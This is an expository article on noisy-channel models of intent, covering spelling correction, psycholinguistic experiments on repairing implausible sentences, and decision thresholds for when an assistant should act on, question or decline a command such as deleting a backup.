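# Treating instructions as noisy observations of an intended program

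## Commands as evidence of what someone meant

A person who gives a computer a command has an operation in mind, but the computer receives only words, either typed or transcribed from speech. Ordinary software runs whatever the words denote. A delete command, for example, removes the file with exactly the name typed, even if the user meant a different file. Another approach treats the words as an observation of the intended operation, much as a reading on an imprecise thermometer is an observation of the temperature. The reading is usually close but occasionally far off, and someone who knows the season and the thermometer can estimate the temperature more accurately than by relying on the reading alone. Spelling correctors and speech recognisers work this way, as do many programs that turn questions into database queries and, in part, the language-model agents that now run commands for people.

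The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write u for the utterance, meaning the words or keystrokes that reach the system, and z for the intended program, meaning the operation the person wanted. Then:

P(z | u, context) ∝ P(u | z) × P(z | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each candidate program by the total over all candidates makes the probabilities add up to one. P(z | context) is the prior, the probability of each program in this situation before considering the utterance. P(u | z) is the channel model, also called the likelihood. It gives the probability that a person who wants program z ends up sending the system utterance u, including through slips and mishearings. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each program after considering both the situation and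 the utterance.

The channel model runs in what looks like the wrong direction, from intention to words. That is its advantage. Nobody can count how often "delete backup-2" means something else, at least not without a large pile of such commands and the truth about each. But anyone with a sample of typing errors can count how often people who want a 3 hit the 2. (The formula as written also assumes that slips depend only on the program and not on the rest of the context, which a tired typist will violate.)

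"Program" is a broad word here. In *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016), the program for "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" is a call to a calendar, and the program for "What is the tallest mountain in Europe?" is a database query. A semantic parser is a model that translates such sentences into programs. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) notes that researchers use "logical form", "meaning representation" and "program" more or less interchangeably. The program is distinct from its result, since the same cancellation can remove three meetings from one calendar and none from another.

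Many semantic parsers learn the posterior directly from examples, without separating the two factors. The kind Liang describes scores each candidate program, exponentiates the scores, and normalizes the results to sum to 1. His toy grammar for "What is the largest prime less than 10?" includes a nonsense rule under which "largest" can mean the minimum. With a weight of +1 on the sensible rule and −1 on the nonsense one, the right program gets a probability of about 0.88 and the wrong one 0.12. The 12% reflects the parser's incomplete training, since English speakers know what "largest" means. A posterior from a real system always mixes this kind of uncertainty with uncertainty about what the person meant.

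### Shannon's channel

The vocabulary comes from telephone engineering. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes a source that selects a message from a set of possible messages, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a channel in which noise disturbs the signal, and a receiver that tries to reconstruct the message. Because the received signal depends on random noise as well as the transmitted signal, the receiver cannot simply reverse the process to recover the message and can only work out how probable each message is.

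Shannon's worked example has a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, through a channel that flips one digit in a hundred. When a 0 arrives, the probability that the source sent a 0 is 0.99, and the probability that it sent a 1 is 0.01. The channel loses 81 bits of information a second, even though it flips only about 10 digits, because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon called this leftover uncertainty equivocation. The posterior in his example equals the reliability of the channel only because zeros and ones start out equally likely, which is rarely true of commands.

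Shannon also put meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". His receiver succeeds once it has the right symbols, whereas a system that takes commands must also work out from the symbols what the person wanted. Warren Weaver addressed this second step in the essay that opens Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). He distinguished three problems: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether the meaning has the desired effect on conduct. For the second problem he suggested, without any mathematics, adding two boxes to Shannon's diagram, a source of "semantic noise" and a "semantic receiver" that decodes the message a second time. His point about redundancy was more solid. Because English is about half redundant, most strings of letters close to a real word are not words, so readers can correct a misspelling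 in a telegram without hesitation.

Combining a prior with a channel model to undo noise came later. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the method to work at IBM in 1967 on machines that read printed characters. Groups at IBM and AT&T Bell Laboratories seem to have first applied it to spelling around 1990, at roughly the same time.

### A corrector for newswire typos

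*A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) describes a Bell Laboratories program that takes words rejected by the Unix spelling checker and ranks possible corrections. Doug McIlroy, who wrote the checker, had deliberately limited it to detecting errors. He thought a corrector that gave users too many implausible candidates would distract more than it helped, so the new program's main purpose was to rank the candidates.

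The program first lists every dictionary word that a single slip could have turned into the typo, where a slip is a dropped letter, an added letter, a wrong letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. For the channel model, it keeps a table of counts for each kind of slip and divides each count by the number of opportunities. The chance of losing a t after a c, for instance, is the number of times "ct" was typed as "c", divided by the number of times "ct" occurred. The researchers estimated the counts without hand-labelled errors. They started with all slips equally likely, ran the program over a year of Associated Press text, counted the slips implied by its corrections, and repeated the process with the new counts. The prior is word frequency in the same text, which has 44 million words, with half an occurrence added to every count so that a word missing from the text does not get zero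 probability.

Their showpiece is "acress", a typo with an unusual number of plausible sources:

| Intended word | Slip | Occurrences in the text | Channel probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actress | t dropped after c | 1,343 | 55 in 470,000 | 37% |
| acres | s added after e | 2,879 | 417 in 13 million | 21% |
| acres | s added after s | 2,879 | 205 in 6 million | 23% |
| across | e typed for o | 8,436 | 93 in 10 million | 18% |
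| access | r typed for c | 2,280 | 0.98 in 4.7 million | 0% |
| caress | c and a swapped | 4 | 0.95 in 580,000 | 0% |
| cress | a added at the start | 0 | 46 in 32 million | 0% |

"Across" is about six times as common as "actress", but the slip it requires is less than one-twelfth as likely, so it is half as probable overall. "Acres" comes first at 45% because two different slips turn it into the same typo and their probabilities add, although neither slip alone gives it a higher probability than "actress". The two rows for "acres" add up to 44% because of rounding.

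The answer is very probably wrong. The newspaper sentence described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour has defined her". When Jurafsky and Martin reran the example with the same slip counts but word frequencies from 404 million words of contemporary American English, "across" narrowly won, which is worse. A prior that includes the neighbouring words corrects the error, because "whose" follows "actress" with probability 0.0010 but follows "across" with probability only 0.000006. Church and Gale (1991), of the Bell Laboratories group, had already added neighbouring words to the program in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*. They found that the words helped, but only with careful estimates for word sequences absent from the training text, and that some of the estimation methods they tried were useless.

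In a broader test, Kernighan and colleagues took 564 typos with exactly two candidate corrections and asked three judges what the writer had intended. On the 329 where at least two judges agreed on one of the candidates, the program's first choice matched theirs 286 times, or 87%. The figure fell to 80% without the prior and 75% without the channel model, and picking the first candidate alphabetically gave 52%. The judges agreed 96% to 99% of the time when scored against one another, though they could see a line or two of surrounding text and the program could not.

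The 235 discarded typos also matter. In about a fifth of all cases, each judge thought the writer had meant the word as typed and the spelling checker had failed to recognize it. The program could not reach that conclusion because its candidates never include the word as typed. This is tolerable for newspaper text, but software that deletes things needs "they meant exactly what they typed" among its candidates, normally with most of the probability.

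The group also checked whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that guesses given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. They sorted the typos into sets of 20 and compared each set's average score with the fraction the program got right. The full program's scores deviated from perfect calibration about as much as chance would produce, and the versions without a prior or without a channel model deviated more. Calibrated scores can inform a decision about whether to act, though uncalibrated scores can still be used to rank candidates.

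### One digit

Suppose a user and an assistant have been discussing a corrupt backup called backup-3, and the user then types "delete backup-2". Both exist. From the conversation alone, the probability that the user wants backup-3 gone is 0.98, against 0.02 for backup-2. A slip between the two digits, in either direction, has probability 0.001. Bayes' rule gives:

- backup-3: 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098
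- backup-2: 0.02 × 0.999 = 0.01998

The posterior probability of backup-3 is 0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.01998), or about 4.7%. The literal reading, which is the program that the received words denote, is about twenty times as probable.

If the conversation makes it 98% likely that a user wants backup-3 deleted, but the user types "delete backup-2", the user probably does want backup-2 deleted, provided users type the right digit 999 times in 1,000. Many people expect the opposite because 98% sounds close to certainty. But the conversation favours backup-3 by 49 to 1, while the keystroke favours backup-2 by 999 to 1, so together they favour backup-2 by about 20 to 1. In 100,000 such conversations, 98,000 users want backup-3 deleted, and 98 of them mistype it as backup-2. The other 2,000 want backup-2 deleted, and 1,998 of them type it correctly. An assistant that silently changed all 2,096 "delete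 backup-2" commands to backup-3 would delete the wrong backup 1,998 times.

If it obeys every one, it destroys the wrong backup 98 times, which is far better but still not good. Taking the conversation into account raises the chance of a wrong digit from one in 1,000 to about one in 21. The prior therefore matters, even though the command as typed is still the more likely reading. Whether a one-in-21 chance justifies asking a question depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do.

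The result is also sensitive to its inputs. With a slip rate of one in 100, the posterior for backup-3 rises to 33%, and at one in 50 it reaches 50%. If the command came through a speech recogniser that confused "two" and "three" one time in 20, the posterior would be 72%, and the literal reading would be the worse guess. The prior matters just as much. At the original typist's slip rate, a prior of 0.90 gives a posterior under 1%, and a prior of 0.999 gives 50%. Slip rates can be measured by counting errors, but the prior of 0.98 came from a person's or model's impression of a conversation, and few people could tell from such an impression whether the right figure was 0.98 or 0.999.

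### Four ways words and intention come apart

The backup example involves noise, which is an accidental change to the utterance, such as a slip of the finger, a dropped word or a recognition error. Words can also fail to match intentions because they are ambiguous or underspecified, or because a faithful command rests on a mistaken belief. The same formula covers all four cases, but the useful evidence comes from a different place in each.

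An utterance can be received without error and still be ambiguous. "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" could mean tomorrow's late meetings, or every meeting from that moment on. People who want either program might well choose those words, so the channel model hardly helps to distinguish the two readings, and the choice depends mainly on the prior. The prior favors the first reading because most people don't cancel all their future meetings.

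An underspecified utterance leaves out information needed to determine the intended program. Ingels (1996), who studied typed requests to a Swedish dialogue system about cars, gives the example of a user who asked for the impact safety of cars with rust protection "better than 3", and then typed only "better than 4". The previous request supplies the rest. His collection of 369 utterances contains 20 gaps of this kind, which the dialogue could fill. When the dialogue cannot fill the gap, as when a user asks for a backup to be moved without indicating where, studying the words more closely will not help, and the posterior stays spread over all the possible destinations.

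Noise is easiest to correct when it produces a non-word such as "acress", because the error is easy to locate. The hardest kind is a slip that yields another valid command. One of the users in the car study asked for the price of a Volvo "from the rear 1988", presumably meaning "year", and a dictionary check can't catch that. Ingels cites an estimate that up to 16% of single typing slips in running text produce another real word. Jurafsky and Martin put the share of real words among spelling errors at 25% to 40%, a figure that also includes confusions such as "piece" for "peace". To find such errors, a corrector has to treat every word as a possible mistake, so its channel model needs a probability that the typist got the word right. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "two of thew", a corrector that assumes one error in 20 words prefers "the" to the rare word "thew" by about 35 to 1. If the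 chance of each slip shrinks in proportion to the overall error rate, the corrector prefers "thew" once typists err less than about once in 670 words, just as the odd reading wins in the backup-2 example when the typist is reliable enough.

Typos are harder to correct in numbers than in words, because numbers have none of the redundancy that Weaver relied on. The keys on either side of 2 are also digits, so hitting one by mistake produces another plausible number. Some modern spelling correctors never change numbers, which is prudent for prose, but they therefore miss the slip in "delete backup-2".

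According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), on 28 February 2017 an authorised employee following an established procedure meant to remove a few servers from Amazon's S3 storage service, but entered one input incorrectly. The command was still valid, and it removed a larger set of servers. Two other subsystems needed a full restart, and S3 did not operate normally again for more than four hours. AWS does not explain how the wrong input came about, so it could have been a misreading or a typing error. The tool now removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Neither change involves inferring what the operator meant.

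The fourth case involves no typing error. Four weeks earlier, an engineer at the software company GitLab was trying to repair the copying of data from its main database server, db1, to the standby, db2 (GitLab, 2017). He decided to remove a directory on db2 but ran the command on db1, "errantly thinking" that it was the standby (Sijbrandij, 2017, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*). He noticed within a second or two, but by the time he had stopped the removal, about 4.5 GB was left of some 300 GB (InfoQ, 2017).

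The engineer's error does not fit cleanly into the psychologist Don Norman's division between slips and mistakes. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines a slip as a proper intention with a result that fails to match it. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes mistakes as "errors of intention", in which a person deliberately chooses the wrong thing. Wiping the standby was a reasonable intention, and the result did not match it, so by that definition the engineer slipped. Yet he typed the command he meant to type, so a channel model that covers only typing errors would miss the error. The model would have to include the chance that someone who wants to wipe the standby issues the command on the wrong machine. Late at night, with two nearly identical names on the screen, that chance is surely higher than one in 1,000. A stronger clue was that the engineer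 believed the directory he was removing was empty, while the one on db1 held the company's live data.

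## How people and language models read implausible sentences

People correct what they read, often without noticing. Many who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" think the daughter received the candle, although the sentence literally says the candle received the daughter. Their reading is more plausible, but it assumes the writer left out "to" before "the daughter". Psychologists have used sentences like this to test whether people weigh plausibility against the likelihood of such an error roughly according to Bayes' rule. An assistant faces the same conflict between the literal and the plausible reading when it receives the instruction "delete backup-2" in a conversation about backup-3.

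Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi ran the best-known experiments in 2013, and *Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) describes the design. Participants read 80 sentences, ten of them implausible, and answered a yes-or-no question about each. After the candle sentence, the question was whether the daughter received something. Readers who took the words literally answered "no", and those who repaired the sentence answered "yes". The researchers made the implausible sentences by swapping roles in five pairs of constructions. Some of these sentences needed one more small word to make sense ("from" in "The businessman benefited the tax law"), and others needed two ("was" and "by" in "The ball kicked the girl").

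If readers weigh a prior against a channel model, they should repair a sentence more readily when a single slip would explain it, and they should suspect a dropped word sooner than an added one. Errors in the surrounding sentences should make them repair more. Nonsense in the surrounding sentences should make them repair less, because a writer who produces a lot of nonsense may mean this piece of it too. All four predictions held:

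| Sentences | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Two changes from a sensible sentence | 93.4% |
| One change away | 56.1% |
| One change away: a word added | 66.1% |
| One change away: a word dropped | 46.0% |
| One change away, with errors in half of the 60 filler sentences | 42.7% |
| One change away, with 5 in 16 sentences implausible instead of 1 in 8 | 72.6% |

### Why a dropped word is the likelier slip

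A writer is more likely to drop a particular word by accident than to add it, because there are fewer ways to drop a word than to add one. "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" has eight words, so a writer who drops one at random drops "to" one time in eight. A writer who adds a random word to "The mother gave the daughter the candle" produces "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" only by choosing "to" and putting it in the right one of eight places. Even if people only ever insert one of fifty short grammatical words, with equal chances, the probability is one in 400. *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment* (Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues, 2018) connects this result with the "size principle" from research on word learning, by which a process with fewer possible outcomes gives each of them more probability.

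By that count, if people drop and add words equally often, a given deletion is fifty times as likely as a given insertion. The readers' answers imply a much smaller ratio. Readers repaired dropped words at odds of 54 to 46 and added words at odds of 34 to 66, which differ by a factor of about 2.3. If they answered in proportion to their posteriors, and the sensible alternatives were equally plausible in both cases, they treated a dropped word as only about 2.3 times as likely as an added one. They correctly treated deletions as more likely, but the data give little reason to think they had the size of the difference right.

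The prior that matters is the chance that this particular writer would produce nonsense on purpose. One sentence in eight in the experiment was nonsense, which helps explain why the literal rate was near one half. A reader with an everyday prior should repair almost every such sentence, since mothers give candles to daughters vastly more often than they give daughters to candles. Raising the share of nonsense to five in sixteen made readers still more literal, but the second group also read twice as many sentences and might have changed their habits as they read. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, removed both the difference in length and the risk that different groups had adopted different strategies, and found the same effect.

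This suggests that the right prior for commands depends on the user's habits as well as on what is sensible in general. An engineer who is deliberately breaking a test system issues many commands that would look like slips if anyone else issued them.

### Allowing for the source

If repair depends on a channel model, it should also depend on who is speaking. In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) had two men record the implausible sentences both with and without a foreign accent. One was an Israeli with near-native English, and the other was a Canadian actor who put on a Hindi accent. Americans listened online and answered according to what they thought the speaker meant. The table gives the average share of literal answers for the two speakers. In the first run, the voice being tested spoke only implausible sentences, so the researchers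 repeated the experiment with sensible ones mixed in.

| Sentence heard | Slip that would explain it | First run: no accent | First run: accent | Repeat: no accent | Repeat: accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | "to" dropped | 57% | 37% | 52% | 44% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | "to" added | 77% | 60% | 72% | 61% |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | "from" dropped | 75% | 59% | 69% | 59% |
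| The tax law benefited from the businessman | "from" added | 88% | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| The ball kicked the girl | "was" and "by" dropped | 95% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | "was" and "by" added | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

Listeners interpreted implausible sentences less literally when the speaker had an accent, if a single slip by the speaker could explain the sentence. The accent had no reliable effect when the explanation required two slips. For the one-slip sentences, the average difference between accented and unaccented speakers was about 17 percentage points in the first run and 9 in the repeat, so the effect is real but its size depends on what else the speaker has said. *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a successful repeat in 2026 that also found the same leniency towards speakers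 with language disorders.

Accented speech is harder to make out, which could have produced the same pattern without any reasoning about errors. To check this, Gibson and colleagues asked another 480 people to write down exactly what they heard, and discarded the 12 recordings, out of 480, that caused trouble. In the rest, errors stayed below 2% for every construction except the first in the table, where they reached 3.4% without an accent and 5.9% with one. These errors were far too few to explain a literal rate of 37%. Konieczny, Scheepers and Hemforth had found something similar in 1994 with German sentences that participants read for themselves. Participants who got their instructions from an experimenter with an English accent more often mistook an unusual word order for the common one.

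Readers also learn which kinds of error to expect, not only how often errors occur. Ryskin and colleagues told people that they would see transcripts of someone's speech, possibly with mistakes, and asked them to retype each sentence and fix anything the speaker had not intended. Everyone saw the same kinds of test sentence, such as "The bat swung the player". The groups differed in 20 other sentences, which had obviously dropped words for one group ("in the nick time"), swapped words for another ("in the time of nick"), and added words, a mixture of errors or no errors for the rest. In the larger of two experiments, with 880 people, those who had seen dropped words were more likely than those who had seen a mixture to repair a test sentence by putting a word back, and those who had seen swapped words were more likely to swap words.

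Seeing added words also made people more willing to restore dropped ones, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest, as speculation, that readers blamed a careless typist for both and a muddled speaker for the swaps. If so, readers were inferring where in the chain the errors arose, which would help a voice assistant too, since a recogniser that mishears digits and a user who confuses two machines call for different repairs. (The paper's summary of the 2013 experiments reverses the effects of surrounding errors and surrounding nonsense. Its own data agree with the original direction for errors: people left more sentences alone when they had seen no errors.)

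Listeners also have less reason to read meaning into a speaker's choice of words when the speaker is unreliable. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally infers that there is a short cup too, since otherwise "the cup" would have been enough. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Grodner and Sedivy (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they listened to such instructions. With an ordinary speaker, listeners looked at the tall cup sooner when a short one stood nearby. The experimenters told another group that the speaker had an impairment that causes language and social problems, and this speaker also misnamed objects and added needless detail. Those listeners showed no sign of the inference.

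When Grodner and Sedivy left out the description and the speaker merely added needless adjectives, listeners drew the inference again. Many people over-describe things, so the habit alone may not have marked the speaker as unreliable. Gardner and colleagues (2021) did get listeners to stop drawing the inference without a description, using a speaker who said too much, said too little and misnamed things. A system makes the same kind of inference when it takes "old" in "delete the old backup" to imply a second backup, and the same reason for dropping it applies when a user's adjectives carry no information.

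### Identity, fidelity and knowledge

Wu and Cai try to fit findings like these into a single set of equations, which they call the rational interlocutor model. In this model, a listener has beliefs about the speaker's identity, fidelity and knowledge. Identity (Π) includes traits such as age, gender and dialect, and determines what the speaker is likely to mean and which words the speaker normally uses for it. For example, "bonnet" probably refers to part of a car when a British speaker says it, and to a hat when an American does. Fidelity (Φ) is how reliably the speaker keeps to those normal words. Knowledge (Λ) is how closely the speaker's messages match what a knowledgeable person of that identity would mean.

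Write m for the message, which plays the part of the intended program z. Then the channel model and the prior are both mixtures:

P(u | m) = Φ × (a bell curve around the normal form of m) + (1 − Φ) × (any form, equally likely)

P(m) = Λ × (what a knowledgeable speaker would mean) + (1 − Λ) × (any message, equally likely)

In Wu and Cai's illustration, hearing the exact words for one message favours that message over a nearby alternative by about 70 to 1 when fidelity is 0.92, but by only about 4 to 1 when fidelity is 0.18. If the prior favours the alternative by 20 to 1, the literal reading has a probability of about 78% with the reliable speaker and about 17% with the unreliable one. This illustrates the accent effect. A speaker's lower knowledge instead flattens the prior. A medically absurd remark surprises a listener more when it comes from an experienced physician than from a first-year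 student, so the listener has more reason to suspect that the physician misspoke.

The model also separates two kinds of unreliability that a single error rate would combine. An accent that makes "ship" sound like "sheep" widens the bell curve, but nobody will confuse either word with "elephant". A speaker who sometimes substitutes unrelated words lowers Φ, so even "ship" and "elephant" can be confused. A voice assistant that confuses "two" with "three" but never "delete" with "copy" has the first kind of unreliability.

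The same fidelity is supposed to explain why people say more to partners they think are less competent. For example, parents use fuller descriptions for younger children, and people reuse a computer's words more when a start-up screen presents it as basic. Wu and Cai derive both this extra effort and listeners' tendency to discount a weak partner's words from the person's belief that the channel is noisy. In their calculations, the extra effort collapses once the channel is so noisy that another descriptor adds too little to be worth saying.

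Much of this is conjecture. The accent and eye-movement findings are empirical but predate the model, and Wu and Cai did not estimate Φ or Λ from them. They chose the values and curve shapes for illustration. They conjecture that linguistic competence is a combination of fidelity and knowledge, and they assume that a single fidelity covers both how well a partner speaks and how well that partner understands. This assumption looks doubtful for machines, as they acknowledge, since a fluent system may still mishear. Their speaker profiles are also schematic: second-language adults have low fidelity and high knowledge, young children are low on both, and artificial partners have high fidelity and low knowledge. The claim that an implausible remark surprises listeners less from a child than from an adult is an untested prediction.

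Wu and Cai's model is also in tension with Ryskin and colleagues' results, because the second half of its channel equation makes every wrong form equally likely and so cannot distinguish a speaker who drops words from one who swaps them. Wu and Cai could assign the difference to identity by treating a typical error as one of the speaker's normal forms, but then identity would account for errors that the equation attributes to noise. Their model also holds each belief at a fixed value, whereas a system that has seen five commands from a new user should be quite unsure how reliable that user is.

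### An early test on chatbots

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave the candle sentences to two early chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT (mostly versions from the winter of 2022–23) and Vicuna (an open model with 13 billion parameters). This was one of twelve experiments they adapted from studies of people, and they ran each item 1,000 times. ChatGPT gave the nonliteral reading more often for sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" than for the version with an added "to". People also do this, but Vicuna did not.

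The other experiments are also relevant to commands. Both models read "bonnet" differently depending on whether the user claimed to be British or American, so they adjusted to identity in Wu and Cai's sense. People also use context to resolve ambiguity. In "The hunter shot the dangerous poacher with the rifle", they more often take the rifle to be the poacher's if the story has mentioned two poachers, because "with the rifle" then helps identify which one is meant. The number of poachers made no such difference to either model. Across all twelve experiments, ChatGPT followed the human pattern in ten and Vicuna in seven. Both systems are long out of date, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models do.

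### From odd sentences to commands

*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) describes a disagreement about what the human answers measure. Some researchers think that people misread the sentence itself, and others that people read it correctly and go wrong only when a question makes them return to it. If the second group is right, the experiments are better evidence of how people answer questions than of how they understand sentences. Gibson describes some evidence that readers correct errors as they read. In a study of 24 people, "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote" produced a late electrical response in the brain that did not appear when the last word was "hearse". Gibson and his colleagues take the response as a sign of correction, since "antidote", unlike "hearse", resembles a word that fits, "anecdote". But the error in "antidote"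 is easy to notice, and the result does not show whether readers also correct a missing "to".

Even if people do repair sentences as they read, that is limited evidence about how to treat commands. Participants lost nothing by wrongly deciding that the daughter got the candle, but an assistant that wrongly changes backup-2 to backup-3 destroys a file. Participants also had to choose yes or no and could not ask the writer what was meant. The test sentences were nearly impossible to mean literally, whereas "delete backup-2" is a sensible request. A listener who repairs more of an accented speaker's odd remarks will also overrule more of the odd remarks that the speaker meant, a drawback of leniency that the 2017 title does not mention.

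The percentages do not show whether readers are calibrated. If 54 readers in 100 repair a sentence, each may think the repair 54% likely and answer accordingly, or 54 may be certain of it and 46 certain of the opposite. A reader who thinks the repair 51% likely and one who thinks it 99% likely may both answer "yes", though only the second has much reason to act on it. A language model's answers would be just as ambiguous if they matched the human average exactly.

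Measuring calibration also requires a right answer to compare with. Kernighan and colleagues had one for their newswire typos, because a reporter had meant a particular word and three judges could usually agree on it. The candle sentence has no such answer, because the experimenters wrote it to be odd and nobody meant to say anything with it.

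## When to act on a guess: LookOut and a command corrector

Even when an assistant is 95% sure that the user wants backup-2 deleted, whether it should delete it also depends on how bad a wrong deletion would be and how much trouble it is to ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that weighed the probability and both of these factors. LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software.

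When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the message would make the user want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut waited. If it was middling, LookOut asked, either in a dialog box or through an animated character that listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If it was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save. When the message gave no definite time, LookOut displayed the most relevant day, week or month, because Horvitz preferred a less precise service that was right to a more precise one that the user might have to undo.

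LookOut had to infer what a user would want next from an email someone else had written, without a command from the user. It calculated the probability with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives features of the text numerical weights and adds them up. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to the calendar and half not. LookOut then collected more examples from each user by storing a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

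The even split could make the probabilities too high. Suppose only a tenth of a user's email calls for the calendar. If the classifier scores a message at 90%, the evidence in the message favours scheduling by 9 to 1, but the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the right probability is 50%. Examples from the user's own email could correct this over time. Horvitz reports no test of calibration, although his rule for choosing among the three actions depends on well-calibrated probabilities.

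### Four outcomes and one threshold

To decide between acting and waiting, Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the user. There are four outcomes:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | A draft appointment saves some work | An unwanted window covers the email |
| LookOut waits | The user opens the calendar by hand | The user reads on undisturbed |

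Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule. The expected utility of acting is the average of the top row, with weights p and 1 − p, and the expected utility of waiting is the same average of the bottom row. Only two differences affect the choice. Write b for the gain from rightly acting, which is the top left outcome minus the bottom left, and h for the loss from wrongly acting, which is the bottom right minus the top right. Acting is better when

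p × b > (1 − p) × h

and the two sides are equal at the threshold probability

p* = h / (h + b)

If an unwanted window is as bad as a wanted appointment is good, the threshold is 50%. If the window is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. If it is only a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20%, so LookOut should sometimes act on a guess that is probably wrong.

The threshold also depends on the user's situation. An interruption does more harm to someone deep in another task, which raises h, and less harm on a large screen, where the new window hides less. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't appear, which raises b. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. If the system has no option to ask, setting the threshold for acting at 90% implies that a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

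Timing also matters, because even an appointment the user wants is a nuisance if it appears before they have finished reading the message. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar. This time increased with message length and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages.

### What a question is worth

Asking the user is usually better than acting wrongly but worse than acting correctly without asking. Horvitz so assigns asking two utilities of its own, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. This produces two thresholds on the probability that the user wants the service. LookOut waits below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the higher one.

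To find the thresholds in a simple case, suppose that a question carries a penalty of c whatever the answer, and that the user always answers correctly. Compared with waiting, asking is worth p × b − c, and acting is worth p × b − (1 − p) × h. Asking beats waiting once p exceeds c/b, and acting beats asking once p exceeds 1 − c/h. If b and h are both 1 and c is 0.1, LookOut should wait below 10%, ask between 10% and 90%, and act above 90%. If c is 0.5 instead, the two thresholds meet at 50%, and LookOut should never ask.

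The sum is different for a command, because a person who gives one wants something done. A "no" to LookOut's question only spares the user a nuisance. If an assistant asks "backup-2 or backup-3?", either answer lets it do something useful. Provided the answer always reveals the right program, asking is worth b − c for certain. Acting on the best guess is worth b with probability p, and −h otherwise. The advantage of asking is therefore

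(b − c) − [p × b − (1 − p) × h] = (1 − p)(b + h) − c

The assistant should act without asking only if (1 − p)(b + h) is below c. The formula includes both b and h because a wrong guess does damage and leaves the job undone, and asking prevents both.

### The cost of deleting the wrong backup

In the backup example, the user typed "delete backup-2", and the slip rate and the conversation together left a 4.7% chance that the user meant backup-3. Suppose the right deletion is worth 1 and asking a question loses 0.1. If the user can undo a deletion without loss, h is 0 and the expected loss from guessing is 0.047 × 1, or 0.047. This is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should delete backup-2. If the deletion is permanent and h is 999, the expected loss from guessing is about 47, and the assistant should keep asking until p exceeds 0.9999.

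The last column of the table below is for an assistant that ignores the conversation and treats both backups as equally likely in advance. Its only source of uncertainty is the typist's slip rate of one in 1,000.

| Loss from a wrong deletion (h) | Probability needed to act without asking | Expected cost of guessing at 4.7% doubt | Expected cost of guessing at 0.1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.047: act | 0.001: act |
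| 1 | 0.95 | 0.094: act | 0.002: act |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.47: ask | 0.01: act |
| 999 | 0.9999 | 47: ask | 1: ask |

The conversation changes the decision only when h is between about 1.1 and 99. If h is lower, the assistant should obey in either case. If h is higher, it should ask before every deletion, even when nothing in the conversation looks odd, because an ordinary typist's slip rate is already too high. If the assistant cannot ask, it should not simply obey. With h at 999, the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing is 99.9%, well above 95.3%.

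One question isn't always enough, because people also make mistakes when they answer. The odds in favour of backup-2 start at about 20 to 1 and have to reach 9,999 to 1, so the answer must be about 490 times as likely to come from someone who wants backup-2 deleted as from someone who wants backup-3 deleted. If the user retypes the name with the usual slip rate, the ratio is 999, and one answer is enough. But if the assistant asks "Delete backup-2?" and one user in 100 clicks "yes" without reading, a "yes" raises the odds to only about 2,000 to 1. Repeating the question won't help much, because someone who didn't read it the first time may well not read it the second. Asking the user to type the name would help more.

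### Small probabilities and double counting

When the stakes are high, small errors in the posterior can do serious harm. If an assistant states a probability of 99.99% but is right only 99.9% of the time, it destroys the wrong file ten times as often as its stated probability implies. Detecting this takes a lot of data. A tester needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. Kernighan and colleagues checked the calibration of their newswire corrector with sets of 20 typos, which was reasonable for ranking spellings but too few to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

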